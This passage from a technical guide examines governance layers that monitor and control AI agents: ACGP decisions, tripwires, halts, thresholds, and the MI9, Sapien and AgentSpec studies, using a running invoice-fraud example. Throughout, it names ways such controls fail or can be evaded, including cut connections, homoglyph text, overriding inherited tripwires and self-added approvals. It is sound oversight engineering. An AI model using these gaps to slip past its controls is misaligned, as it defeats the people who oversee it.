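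Microsoft's documents also differ on how to classify changed actions. Microsoft's ACS announcement treats redaction as an effect that the host applies alongside a verdict, while the toolkit's version uses `transform`. The same redacted email could therefore count as `allow` in one log and `transform` in another. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines four decision outcomes (`allow`, `deny`, `escalate` and `warn`), but not `transform`. Anyone counting changed actions from audit records needs to know which outcome the host assigns to them.

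Two other specifications have interventions that fall between the usual categories. AEGIS, a specification for a governance engine, has `CONSTRAIN`, which approves a request but attaches restrictions that software can enforce. For example, the host might pay the $30,000 only through an account that allows recall for 24 hours. Unlike `transform`, `CONSTRAIN` leaves the request unchanged, but the host must not run it without the restrictions. The Agent Governance Protocol (AGP), from the banking body BIAN, has `quarantine`, which holds the whole task for review. This stops as much work as halting the run, but the review makes it similar to an escalation.

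### Advisory and enforcing modes

As described earlier, an ACGP `block` binds the host only in active, or enforcing, mode. The mode changes the effect of the other decisions too:

| Decision | Passive mode | Active mode |
|---|---|---|
| `ok` | Advice to proceed | Permission to proceed |
| `nudge` | The agent must acknowledge it but may proceed unchanged | Depends on the nudge settings |
| `escalate` | Advice to involve a person | The action waits for a person or a timeout |
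| `block` | Advice not to proceed | The layer refuses the action |
| `halt` | A signal to stop | The layer terminates execution |

Active mode requires more of the software than passive mode. For example, an action waiting for approval must survive a restart. If the host kept the pending $30,000 payment only in memory, a crash could lose the request, and the agent might later propose the payment again while the reviewer was approving the first one. ACGP requires the runtime to fail closed if it cannot store the pending action safely.

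Losing contact with the Governance Steward doesn't change the mode. If the connection fails during an active session, the fallback decision is binding too. Without this rule, an attacker could make enforcement merely advisory by cutting the connection.

Some systems divide advisory mode further. *ADR-003* (2026), a design decision from a small open-source project, defines three modes. A policy that would deny an action only writes to the log in `log_only`, gives advice in `guide`, and blocks the action in `enforce`. New installations start in `log_only`, and the project recommends `enforce` for production after a trial period.

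An agent that reads advice may change its behaviour, so the team may not see what it would have done alone. A trial meant to measure how often the rules would refuse normal work should therefore only log. For new policies, Kaptein and colleagues recommend computing and logging the scores without acting on them, then checking the results against a representative sample of runs before turning on enforcement.

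A log-only trial can overstate the number of refusals. Suppose the log shows six payments in one run that the policy would have blocked. Under Policies on Paths, the first Block would have ended the task, so the agent would not have attempted the other five. Under ACGP, the agent would have read the first refusal and might have stopped paying that supplier. The first would-be refusal in each run is the most reliable evidence, because everything after it depends on a payment that enforcement would have prevented.

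Advisory decisions in ACGP's passive mode still add to the agent's trust debt. In the example settings of ACGP's *Blueprints, Traces & Evaluation* (2026), each `block` adds 2 points, and above 6 points the agent enters a restricted mode in which `ok` and `nudge` become `escalate`. Four advisory blocks in quick succession would bring the total to about 8. The layer would then recommend human review even for harmless lookups, and would keep doing so for more than five hours as the debt decayed by 5% an hour. If the team switched to active mode during that time, those lookups would have to wait for human review.

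### The ACGP nudge contract

A `nudge` suggests that the agent change its action. For the $30,000 invoice, the layer might suggest paying on the due date instead of today. In the format that ACGP defines for such changes, with invented values, the suggestion would be:

```
"modifications": [
  {
    "field": "args.pay_date",
    "suggested_value": "2026-10-30",
    "reason": "New supplier: pay on the due date"
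  }
]
```

In passive mode, the agent must acknowledge the nudge and may then pay today anyway. In active mode, the result depends on whether the nudge includes changes and on two settings. `nudge_behavior` determines whether the agent should proceed or retry, and `allow_local_auto_apply` determines whether the runtime may make the changes itself. ACGP sets out the combinations in a table of twelve rows, and the active half comes down to this:

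| Does the nudge include changes? | May the runtime apply them? | `acknowledge_and_proceed` | `acknowledge_and_retry` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | The action runs after the agent acknowledges | The action does not run; the agent must resubmit |
| Yes | No | The runtime refuses the action | The agent must resubmit with the changes |
| Yes | Yes | The runtime may apply the changes and run the action after acknowledgement; if it can't do this safely, it refuses | The same, except that the agent must resubmit if the runtime does not apply the changes |

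The refusal in the second row is easy to cause by accident. A policy author might choose `acknowledge_and_proceed` because it sounds lenient. But if the nudge includes a new payment date, the runtime is not allowed to apply it, the agent has no permission to resubmit, and the payment cannot continue unchanged, so the runtime has to refuse the payment. A team can find this problem before deployment by checking whether any policy that suggests changes uses `acknowledge_and_proceed`.

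A log entry of `decision=nudge` can therefore mean that the agent paid the invoice today, paid it later, was told to resubmit or could not pay at all. To interpret the entry, an auditor needs the mode, both settings, the suggested changes and a record of whether the payment ran.

The acknowledgement is weak evidence that the model took the nudge into account. ACGP requires the acknowledgement to be visible in the messages between the components, but a host program could send one automatically without showing the nudge to the model. Even a model that read the nudge could acknowledge it without considering the advice.

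An agent can also get stuck in a loop, resubmitting the same payment without the new date and getting the same nudge each time. ACGP recommends that repeated nudges increase trust debt. In the example settings each nudge adds 0.5 points, so an agent that starts with no debt would pass 6 points on the thirteenth nudge in quick succession, and that nudge would become an `escalate`. A simple limit on retries, such as three per invoice, would involve a person sooner and be easier to explain.

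In an older ACGP draft, the example adapter for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, applied the suggested changes and forwarded the request immediately, with no acknowledgement. Software built from that draft could run a changed payment that would be refused or sent back to the agent under the current contract.

### The scope of an ACGP halt

`halt` is ACGP's strongest decision, and only a tripwire can produce it. Its scope should be the clearest of all, but the documents describe it in several ways.

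| Source | What a halt ends | What happens to the next invoice |
|---|---|---|
| *Blueprints, Traces & Evaluation* | The current governed action | The agent can process it |
| *Core Concepts & Terminology* | "Execution" | Unclear |
| *Tripwires & Safety Semantics* | The governed session | It waits for a new session |
| *Glossary* | The agent, completely | It waits until someone releases the agent |

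In the `halt` entry of the table in ACGP's core document, "execution" could mean the whole run or a single action. The parallel phrase for `block` is "execution is denied", where the word must mean a single action, so it might mean the same for `halt`.

The reading that `halt` ends the session has the clearest support. ACGP's *Tripwires & Safety Semantics* (2026) recommends `block` for limits that should stop an action without ending the session, and `halt` for conditions that should end the session immediately. However, this part of the specification is labelled informative, so implementations don't have to follow it. ACGP's *Glossary* goes further and says the agent stops completely, but a glossary entry is a weak basis for a requirement.

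The rules about resuming suggest that a halt lasts beyond one action. For agents in the two highest risk tiers, ACGP requires several people to authorise resuming from a halt. Under its standard profile, two of three approvers must agree and at least an hour must pass. For other agents, ACGP allows an implementation to require clearance before "halted runtimes" resume. These rules would make no sense if the agent could continue with the next invoice by itself, but they don't define what stays stopped in the meantime.

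A worked example in ACGP makes the question harder. It tracks the trust debt of one agent in a middle risk tier:

| Time | Decision | Trust debt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `block` | 2.0000 |
| 10:30 | `block` | 3.9494 |
| 11:00 | `nudge` plus flag | 4.4494 |
| 12:00 | `halt` | 9.2269 |
| 12:10 | `block` | 11.1483 |

Ten minutes after the halt, the layer evaluates another action from the same agent, and the example mentions no release. Perhaps an operator released the agent, or the host started a new session under the same `agent_id`. The `block` at 12:10 might also be how the layer turns away a halted agent, although the example gives no reason for the block. The example is informative and meant to show the arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that a halt ends only one action, but readers can't determine the scope of a halt from it either.

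Suppose a tripwire halts the accounts-payable agent for trying to pay a supplier on a fraud list, and the host opens a new session whenever an invoice arrives. If the halt ended only the session, the agent could be paying invoices again within minutes. Trust debt might not prevent this. In the example settings, a halt adds 5 points and restrictions begin at 6, so an agent with a clean history would start its next session under closer monitoring but with no change to its decisions.

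ACGP does define one control that outlasts the session, a kill switch that prevents further governed actions until someone clears it. ACGP requires one for agents in the highest risk tier. Confusingly, the core document also calls `halt` a "kill-switch", but the kill switch described here is a separate control that an authorised operator activates by hand, outside the protocol's normal messages.

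Earlier drafts treated the two strongest decisions, `block` and `halt`, almost alike. The older adapter returned the same refusal for both, and a diagram in another ACGP draft put them on one branch, with the note "Action blocked or session terminated". An implementation that still works this way would return `halt` correctly but let the agent continue.

A company can test which reading a product follows. In a test system with active mode on, it triggers a halt and, before releasing anything, has the agent propose a harmless action twice:

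| Same session | New session, same `agent_id` | Scope of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Runs | The action |
| Refused | Runs | The session |
| Refused | Refused | The agent |

The company's own policy can then state the scope it needs. For the accounts-payable agent, it might read: "Halt refuses the pending action, cancels queued payments and ends the run. The host refuses every action from this `agent_id`, in any session, until the head of finance releases the agent. Any agents working on this agent's behalf also stop."

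## Writing tripwires

A company that wants a person to look at large payments to new suppliers can write this as a tripwire. In ACGP's format, a tripwire that catches the $30,000 invoice could be:

```
tripwires:
  - id: new_supplier_large_payment
    when:
      hook: "tool_call"
      tool: "pay_invoice"
    condition:
      all:
        - args.amount > 25000
        - meta.supplier_age_days < 30
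    on_fail:
      decision: escalate
      reason: "Recently added supplier: ask finance to approve this invoice"
    eval_tier: 0
    latency_budget_ms: 100
    requires_state: false
```

The layer evaluates tripwires before it computes any score.

### The parts of a tripwire

The trigger, `when`, names a point in the agent's loop and, optionally, a tool. Here the layer evaluates the condition only before a call to `pay_invoice`. A tripwire without `when` applies to everything the agent does. ACGP applies a tripwire's intervention whenever the condition refers to a missing field. A database search has no `amount` field, so without the trigger, this tripwire would send every search to a human reviewer.

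The condition describes the violation, so the tripwire fires only when both comparisons in the `all` list are true. `args` holds the arguments that the model wrote, while `meta` holds data that the host supplies, so `meta` is the safer source for the supplier's age. ACGP's condition language cannot subtract one date from another, so the host has to calculate the age and pass it on as a number. The host also has to convert foreign currency, and the condition has to use the converted figure. Otherwise, a payment of 24,000 British pounds will not trigger the tripwire, even though it is worth more than $25,000.

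The `on_fail.decision` field sets the fixed intervention, which can be `nudge`, `escalate`, `block` or `halt`. Escalation suits this case because most new suppliers are genuine, and a reviewer can phone the supplier to check. For a supplier on a fraud list, `block` makes more sense. The `reason` text is required. Here it gives the agent its next step without revealing the $25,000 limit.

The time budget for evaluating a condition depends on where its data is. By default, a condition that uses only data in memory (`eval_tier: 0`) has 100 milliseconds, and one that looks something up in a local store (`eval_tier: 1`) has 300. If evaluation takes longer, the intervention applies. The budget covers only the time after the evaluation engine receives the trace, so it excludes network time and the time the host spends looking up the supplier's age. The agent may wait much longer than 100 milliseconds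 without exceeding the budget.

`requires_state: false` means that the condition uses only the current trace. A tripwire that depends on earlier actions must have `requires_state: true` and can read that history only through approved functions such as `exceeds_rate`, which checks how often an agent has acted.

An author can also add a `severity` of `standard`, `critical` or `severe`, but this has no effect on the decision. A severe tripwire with `decision: escalate` still escalates. According to a concept page on ACGP's site, however, severe tripwires always halt, and the highest severity wins when several fire. The page uses the protocol's older tier names, so it probably predates the current specification. Authors who learned from it may expect the `severe` label to stop the agent.

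### Tracing the payment

For the $30,000 invoice, the trigger matches, 30,000 is more than 25,000 and 1 is less than 30. The tripwire fires and the payment waits for a person. Small changes to the action give different results:

| Proposed action | Trigger | Amount over 25,000 | Supplier under 30 days old | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $30,000 to a supplier added yesterday | Matches | True | True | Escalate |
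| Pay $30,000 to a supplier added six years ago | Matches | True | False | Does not fire |
| Pay $25,000 to a supplier added yesterday | Matches | False | True | Does not fire |
| Refund $30,000 to a supplier added yesterday | Does not match | — | — | Does not fire |
| Pay $30,000, supplier's age missing | Matches | True | No value | Escalate |

When the tripwire does not fire, the layer still runs its other checks. The refund needs a tripwire of its own.

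The outcome is harder to predict for a $40 payment with no supplier age. The amount is under the limit, so the `all` list cannot be true whatever the age. Software that stops at the first false comparison lets the payment continue, while software that evaluates every comparison finds that the age is missing and escalates. ACGP's tripwire specification doesn't specify which behavior is correct.

### A small condition language

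ACGP conditions consist of comparisons, a few functions, and `all`, `any` and `NOT`. They have no loops, variables or arithmetic. Evaluating a condition cannot open a file, use the network, start a program or change stored data. ACGP also forbids implementations from passing conditions to a general-purpose interpreter such as Python's `eval`.

Some of the data that tripwires check comes from outsiders. If the layer built a line of Python from the invoice text and ran it, a fraudster could put code in the invoice. Side effects would cause subtler errors. If evaluating a tripwire also added the payment to a daily total, the layer would count the payment twice when the host retried after a lost connection. The outcome could also depend on which tripwire the layer evaluated first.

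Without loops, most conditions finish quickly, but pattern matching can still be slow. Many programming languages match text by backtracking, which means trying one way to fit the pattern and, if that fails, trying another. The pattern `^(a+)+$` accepts any string made only of the letter a. Given thirty a's and an exclamation mark, a backtracking engine may try all 2²⁹ ways of dividing the letters into groups, about 537 million, before it reports that there is no match. Each extra letter doubles the work. An attacker could put such a string in an invoice that the agent reads. Under ACGP the tripwire would time out and fire, which could hold up legitimate work.

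ACGP requires patterns that work with RE2, a matching library whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. These patterns can't use backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier text, or lookaround, which makes a match depend on the text around it. ACGP also rejects patterns longer than 1,024 characters.

The small language cannot compare two fields, so an author can't write "the payment exceeds the purchase order". The host has to make that comparison and supply the answer, for example as `meta.exceeds_order`. Part of the policy is then in the host's code, where someone reviewing the policy file won't find it.

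### What validation at load time catches

When a policy file (a blueprint, in ACGP) loads, the software must parse every condition and check its operators, functions, arguments and fields. One invalid tripwire prevents the whole blueprint from activating. Typical mistakes fare as follows:

| Condition | Mistake | Does validation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `arg.amount > 25000` | `arg` instead of `args` | Yes |
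| `count_payments(tool)` | Unknown function | Yes |
| `exceeds_rate(agent_id, 100)` | Missing argument | Yes |
| `args.ammount > 25000` | Misspelt field | Only if the validator knows the tool's arguments |
| `args.amount > 250000` | An extra zero | No |
| `args.amount < 25000` | Wrong direction | No |

If the misspelt field gets through, it will be missing from every payment, so the tripwire will fire every time. That is a nuisance, but the team will notice it. The extra zero is more dangerous because the tripwire will not fire when it should.

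A blueprint with a valid structure can also fail validation because of its meaning. According to ACGP's *Blueprint Schema Reference*, the JSON Schema that a text editor might use checks only structure, and the runtime or software library has to check meaning.

ACGP recommends that implementations include a tripwire called `spend_cap_exceeded`, with the condition `args.total_spend > args.budget_limit`. This condition compares two fields, which ACGP's own formal grammar does not allow, so a strict validator would reject it.

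The same problem affects the running total needed to catch split payments. ACGP lists a function, `recent_tool_sum`, that adds up a field over earlier calls, and an author would naturally write:

```
recent_tool_sum("pay_invoice", "args.amount", "1d") > 25000
```

The formal grammar omits this function and allows only a field on the left of a comparison. Even if a product accepts the line, ACGP doesn't specify whether the sum includes the payment under evaluation. If it doesn't, two payments of $15,000 get through, because the sum is only $15,000 when the second is evaluated. The tripwire can't add the pending amount because the language has no addition. A team that needs this limit should ask the vendor whether the function counts the pending payment, or have the host supply the total.

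### The polarity trap

An ACGP tripwire fires when its condition is true. ACGP also has rule checks, which run after the tripwires, and its example of one follows the opposite convention. The condition describes what the policy permits, and the layer intervenes when it is false. For a $50,000 limit on trades, ACGP's examples are:

```
tripwire:    args.trade_value > 50000
rule check:  args.trade_value <= 50000
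```

Both block a $60,000 trade. They are easy to confuse because both put the intervention under `on_fail`. In a tripwire, "fail" means that the agent's action failed review, even though the condition was true.

Suppose the accounts-payable team has a rule check that blocks payments above $25,000. It decides to make this a tripwire and copies the condition unchanged:

| Payment | Tripwire with `args.amount > 25000` | Tripwire with the copied `args.amount <= 25000` |
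|---|---|---|
| $40 | Passes | Blocked |
| $30,000 | Blocked | Passes |

The copied condition is valid, so the blueprint loads. In enforcing mode, the team would soon notice that routine payments had stopped. In advisory mode, or for a tool the agent rarely uses, the mistake could go unnoticed for much longer. Copying a tripwire's condition into a rule check reverses the policy in the same way.

ACGP's sample output for a lint tool, a program that reviews policies before deployment, contains an inverted condition. For a tripwire on daily trades, the tool suggests `exceeds_rate(agent_id, 50, "1d") == false`. That condition is true while the agent is within its limit, so if the tripwire loaded, it would fire on permitted trades and not on excess ones. The suggestion also breaks the grammar, which would prevent it from loading.

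Conditions with several parts are harder to convert. As a rule check, the new-supplier policy would be:

```
any:
  - args.amount <= 25000
  - meta.supplier_age_days >= 30
```

To turn the original condition into a tripwire, the author has to reverse both comparisons and change `any` to `all`. If `any` stays, the tripwire fires on every payment above $25,000 and on every payment to a new supplier, however small. Putting `NOT` around that condition is safer.

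ACGP states the polarity of tripwires outright, but readers have to infer the polarity of rule checks from the example. Under ACGP, a "matching" rule check with `flag: true` flags the action. If "matching" means that the condition is true, the layer would flag every permitted trade.

A few test cases will expose reversed conditions. ACGP lets an author embed these in the blueprint as fixtures, each pairing a sample action with its expected outcome. To test a payment limit, the author needs fixtures for at least one payment well below the limit, one exactly at it and one above it.

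### The inheritance trap

A blueprint can extend a parent blueprint, so a company can write common tripwires once and let each department add its own. By default, the child blueprint keeps the parent's tripwires and adds its own, but if it defines a tripwire with an `id` that the parent already uses, the child's version replaces the parent's.

In ACGP's example, the parent blocks trades above $50,000, and one trading desk reuses the id `max_trade` to lower the limit to $25,000. The merge rule does not require the new version to be stricter. A regional finance office could extend the company's blueprint with:

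```
tripwires:
  - id: new_supplier_large_payment
    condition: args.amount > 250000
    on_fail:
      decision: nudge
      reason: "Large payment: please check"
```

The $30,000 payment no longer sets off the tripwire. The child has raised the limit tenfold and weakened the intervention. It has also dropped the trigger, because its definition replaces the parent's entirely. Such an override can also happen by accident, when two authors choose an obvious name such as `payment_limit` for different rules.

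Score thresholds have some protection against this. When a blueprint's threshold is looser than the default for the agent's risk tier, the layer uses the default. Tripwires have no equivalent minimum.

A child blueprint never needs to reuse its parent's id to be stricter. It can add a tripwire under a new id, and if both tripwires fire, the layer applies the stricter decision. A company can therefore have its deployment software stop at every reused id and ask the parent blueprint's owner to approve the change. This is easier than having the software check whether the new condition is stricter, which is simple for numbers but difficult for text patterns.

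Pinning the parent to an exact version does not help, because the child makes the change. The merged blueprint must list its ancestors, but ACGP does not require it to list the tripwires that a child replaced, so a reviewer has to compare the parent with the merged result to find them. Running the parent's fixtures against the merged blueprint would also reveal the problem, because the $30,000 payment would no longer wait for approval. ACGP's merge rules don't cover fixtures, so the team has to arrange this test itself.

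### False alarms and misses in text matching

Comparisons of amounts and dates rarely go wrong once the fields are correct. Text matching is less reliable because the same text can mean different things, and there are many ways to write the same thing.

One of ACGP's recommended built-in tripwires blocks any content containing `AKIA`, the opening letters of many access keys for Amazon's cloud service. SLOVAKIA also contains those letters, so if the accounts-payable agent writes the country's name in capitals in an email to a supplier there, the layer will block the email and report a leaked secret. A pattern that also required the 16 characters that follow `AKIA` in a real key would avoid this.

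Another built-in tripwire looks for destructive database commands, including the word `DROP`, and halts the agent unless the table is on an approved list. A harmless search for invoices marked "DROP SHIPMENT" could end the session. The tripwire may also miss a real attack such as `drop table suppliers`, because databases generally accept commands in lower case and ACGP doesn't specify whether its `contains` operator ignores case.

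Attackers can also disguise text. ACGP requires Unicode normalisation before pattern matching, which makes two encodings of "é" match. Normalisation does not make a Cyrillic "а" match the Latin "a", although they look identical on screen. A fraudster on a list of banned names could get past a text match by replacing one letter with its lookalike.

Broader patterns miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. Where possible, a tripwire should use a structured field, such as a supplier's ID number, which has one correct form. If it must match text, the choice of intervention should depend on how often the match is wrong, because a person can dismiss a mistaken escalation in a minute, but a mistaken halt stops much more work.

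### Rules over sequences

A condition on a single call cannot catch a violation that spans several calls, such as the read-then-email breach described earlier. It also cannot catch an agent that changes a supplier's bank details and then pays that supplier before a manager has confirmed the new details.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a governance framework that handles such rules with finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when a specified event occurs. For the bank details, it could be:

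| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent changes a supplier's bank details | Unconfirmed |
| Unconfirmed | A manager confirms the details | Idle |
| Unconfirmed | The agent proposes a payment to that supplier | Violation |

The current state replaces the full history, as the task summary does in Policies on Paths. MI9's rules can also include time limits. They typically cover fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them.

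MI9 keeps separate machines for each agent, but the bank-details rule needs one for each supplier. If an agent changed the details of two suppliers, a manager's confirmation of the first change would return the agent's machine to Idle and clear the second change as well. MI9 also discards a machine when the agent's session ends, so an agent could change a supplier's details in one session and pay that supplier in the next without triggering the rule.

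The paper's main example is a rule that a manager must approve a bank transfer. The machine starts a 60-second timer when the agent calls the transfer tool, and it reports a violation if no approval arrives in that time. This prevents an unapproved transfer only if the host holds the money until the timer ends. Otherwise the layer detects the violation after the transfer. Sixty seconds is also very little time to investigate a new supplier.

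The paper claims that events arriving too late for the layer to put them in order can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That is hard to reconcile with the transfer example. If a manager approves after 50 seconds but the message takes another 15 to arrive, the machine will wrongly report that the approval is missing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 1,033 scenarios used to evaluate MI9, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the governance logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. It is therefore unclear how much the results reflect the state machines rather than a language model's account of what those machines would do. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools. But it stopped only about 58% of attempted violations, which is the more important figure for an irreversible payment.

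The reported false positive rate, 0.0121, is also easy to misread. Wang, Singhal and colleagues divide false alarms by the number of detections instead of the usual number of harmless cases. They list the figure under a percentage heading, so it could mean 1.2% or 0.012%. Of the 1,033 scenarios, 362 were harmless and only 9 involved privilege escalation, one of the risks for which they propose sequence rules. They acknowledge that MI9 still needs tests in live systems and against deliberate attacks.

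An organisation may not need to invent its own notation for sequence rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for rules about events, their data and their timing, together with MonPoly, an existing program that monitors such rules. A payment rule in a notation of this kind could be:

```
pay(invoice, supplier, amount) AND amount > 25000
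  IMPLIES ONCE[0,7 days] approve(invoice, supplier, amount)
```

The rule requires an approval within the previous seven days for the same invoice, supplier and amount. According to the study, such rules require complete records from a trustworthy source. This rule would offer no protection if the agent could add its own approval to the records.

### Listing permitted sequences

A policy can also describe the sequences of actions that an agent may follow and block everything else. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a policy engine from Google that works this way. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a policy for that task. This model does not read emails, invoices or other outside content, so an attacker can't use them to influence the policy.

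Adapted to the running example, a Sapien policy could be:

```
read_invoice@inv . pay_invoice(supplier=PREDICATE(same_supplier),
                               amount=PREDICATE(same_amount))
```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` stores the invoice. The two predicates are short Python functions that compare the proposed payment with the stored invoice. The agent may read an invoice and then pay the supplier named on it the amount due. Sapien blocks any other tool call.

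This approach covers attacks that nobody thought to list. Across four models, agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents. To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy permitted any version of the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents facing malicious instructions, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks on Toolathlon.

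Sapien would still let the fraudulent $30,000 payment through, because it matches the invoice. Tiffany and colleagues leave it to a separate policy, run afterwards, to determine whether a permitted action also needs human approval. The new-supplier tripwire could serve as that policy.

### AgentSpec's trigger, check and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a rule language with nearly the same parts as an ACGP tripwire. The new-supplier rule could be:

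```
rule @new_supplier_large_payment
trigger
  pay_invoice
check
  amount_above_25000
  supplier_added_recently
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The rule applies when every predicate under `check` is true, so AgentSpec has the same polarity as a tripwire, although the word "check" might suggest requirements the payment must meet. Its interventions differ more. `user_inspection` prompts a person, `llm_self_examine` reports the violation to the model and has it plan again, `invoke_action` runs a predefined action, and `stop` ends the agent's task. None of them simply refuses one payment and lets the agent continue with the next invoice.

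Each predicate is a Python function, so an author can subtract dates or compare two fields. But a reviewer has to read the code to learn what `supplier_added_recently` means, and the language does not prevent a predicate from running slowly or changing data.

The evaluation covered three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, the researchers used a dataset of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote their rules from its descriptions of the risks. The rules caught 333 of the agents' 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The researchers found that in two categories, with 58 attempts between them, the code did not contain the intended fault. Without those attempts, the rules caught 91%, consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%.

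The researchers inspected the 333 intercepted programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless, even though every instruction in the dataset was meant to be risky. The test included no ordinary programming work, so it can't show how often the rules would interrupt a normal user.

For household robots, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten risk categories, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. For self-driving cars, every run complied with the traffic rules, but the test covered only eight scenarios, and the rules came from an earlier project on the same scenarios. These results show that AgentSpec can express rules for known risks, but they provide much less evidence about how it handles unforeseen ones.

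The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, using a tenth of the code and robot cases as examples and testing the rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of risky code. Some failures resembled those of text matching. After reading examples about certain system files, the model wrote rules that protected only the files named there and missed similar ones. In response to a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. The paper also reports 95.56% for the robot rules, but this figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it both as the share of risky cases caught and as precision, the share of interventions that were justified.

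### Fixed rules and model-based judges

Speed is one clear advantage of fixed rules, and the AgentSpec tests support it. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent took about 25 seconds to complete a task. ACGP gives an expected time of 500 to 5,000 milliseconds for a language model to score one action.

Fixed rules also give reproducible answers, and an attacker cannot write anything in an invoice that would make a payment of 30,000 pass a check for amounts under 25,000. A language model reading the same invoice might accept a false explanation of why the payment is urgent.

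A fixed rule covers only what its author anticipated. It can't be used to judge whether "strategic consulting, phase 2" describes real work or whether an email fairly summarizes a contract, but a language model can make a reasonable attempt at both.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. Breaking a "hard" rule leads to a block or an escalation, while breaking a "soft" rule produces a warning that a language model can weigh with other evidence. Payments above a limit fall under a hard rule. For destructive commands, a fixed rule runs first and a language model then assesses the command. The paper's example does not show whether the model can release a command that the fixed rule caught. If it can, an attacker who misleads the model can get past the rule. The framework has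 not been tested in production or compared with other approaches.

In a sample log from the paper, the policy required approval "after email is generated". A language model read the activity log, found an entry recording that the agent had generated the email, and concluded that the condition was true. A fixed rule could have checked for that entry faster, without a model.

In Sapien's narrower division of work, code checks everything it can, and a language model answers a specific yes-or-no question about the remaining values, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. ACGP keeps language-model evaluation out of tripwires altogether, but its `contains_entity` function, which looks for things such as bank accounts or sanctioned organisations in text, may depend on a trained model. Two products could then classify the same supplier name differently, and in ACGP's example a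 match halts the agent.

For the $30,000 payment, the amount and the supplier's age are enough to require a review. A language model could also read the invoice and compare it with the company's orders. If it finds a mismatch, the layer can escalate a payment too small to trigger the tripwire. A favourable answer from the model should not release a payment that did trigger it.

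## Setting thresholds

The new-supplier tripwire catches the $30,000 payment because its author foresaw that kind of fraud. For actions that no tripwire covers, the layer can compute a score and compare it with thresholds. Harmful payments go through if the thresholds are too high, while the finance team has to review too many routine payments if they are too low.

### From five scores to one decision

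ACGP scores each step from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, where 1 is best. The policy author gives each dimension a weight within a permitted range, and the weights must add up to 1. The weighted average is the quality score, and the risk score is the shortfall from perfect quality:

```
quality = score_1 × weight_1 + … + score_5 × weight_5
risk    = 1 − quality
```

With invented scores, the $30,000 payment might come out like this:

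| Dimension | Permitted weight | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning quality | 0.20–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge grounding | 0.15–0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Ethical alignment | 0.15–0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Tool safety | 0.15–0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Context awareness | 0.10–0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| **Quality** | | 1.00 | | **0.69** |

The risk score is 0.31. The intervention depends on the agent's Governance Tier, which sets three default thresholds. A score above the third threshold leads to `block`.

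| Tier | Typical use | `ok` up to | `nudge` up to | `escalate` up to | Decision at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-0 | Read-only bots | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | `ok` |
| GT-1 | Scripted agents | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | `nudge` |
| GT-2 | Customer service | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | `nudge` |
| GT-3 | Business processes | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | `nudge` |
| GT-4 | Financial systems | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | `escalate` |
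| GT-5 | Life-safety systems | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | `escalate` |

The choice of tier therefore decides whether a person sees this payment. ACGP's *Risk Assessment & Governance Tiers* bases the tier on an Agent Risk Score, which adds up ratings for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how long the agent keeps running). None of the three measures how much damage the agent's tools can do. An accounts-payable agent rated 3, 1 and 3 would score 7 and fall in GT-2, although the same page gives financial systems as the typical use of GT-4. The page includes a later step in which teams check whether their field requires stricter handling, and a team with a payment agent should take that step seriously. According to ACGP's *Known Limitations*, agents also report their own risk scores, with no independent verification, so the company should assign the tier itself.

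A policy can set its own thresholds, but ACGP always applies the lower of the policy's threshold and the tier's default. A team that wants people, not software, to make every refusal might set `escalate` to 1.0 so that nothing is blocked automatically. A GT-4 agent would still use 0.45, and the layer would block everything above it. The rule protects only the tier defaults, so a child blueprint can undo stricter thresholds that its parent set, just as it can replace a parent's tripwire.

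The specification gives no basis for these numbers. ACGP's *Core Concepts & Terminology* (2026) standardises the weighted average but lets vendors decide how to score each dimension. Two products could assign risk scores of 0.31 and 0.15 to the same payment, and both would conform.

Recomputing scores from a log is worthwhile because even the specification's own sample contains an error. One sample evaluation prints a quality of 0.8035, but its scores and weights give 0.7240. For that GT-2 agent, the error changes the outcome from `nudge` to `ok`.

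### A serious problem inside a good average

Tool safety includes whether the agent has permission to take an action. Suppose an action scores 0 on tool safety, which has a weight of 0.20, and 1 on everything else. Its quality is 0.80 and its risk is 0.20, so GT-2 allows it. GT-3 also allows it, because a score exactly on a boundary gets the less severe decision. Even GT-4 and GT-5 return only a `nudge`.

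Raising the weight on tool safety barely helps. The maximum weight is 0.25, so a complete failure adds at most 0.25 to the risk, which is still a `nudge` in GT-5. Under the default thresholds, no tier sends an action to a person because of tool safety alone.

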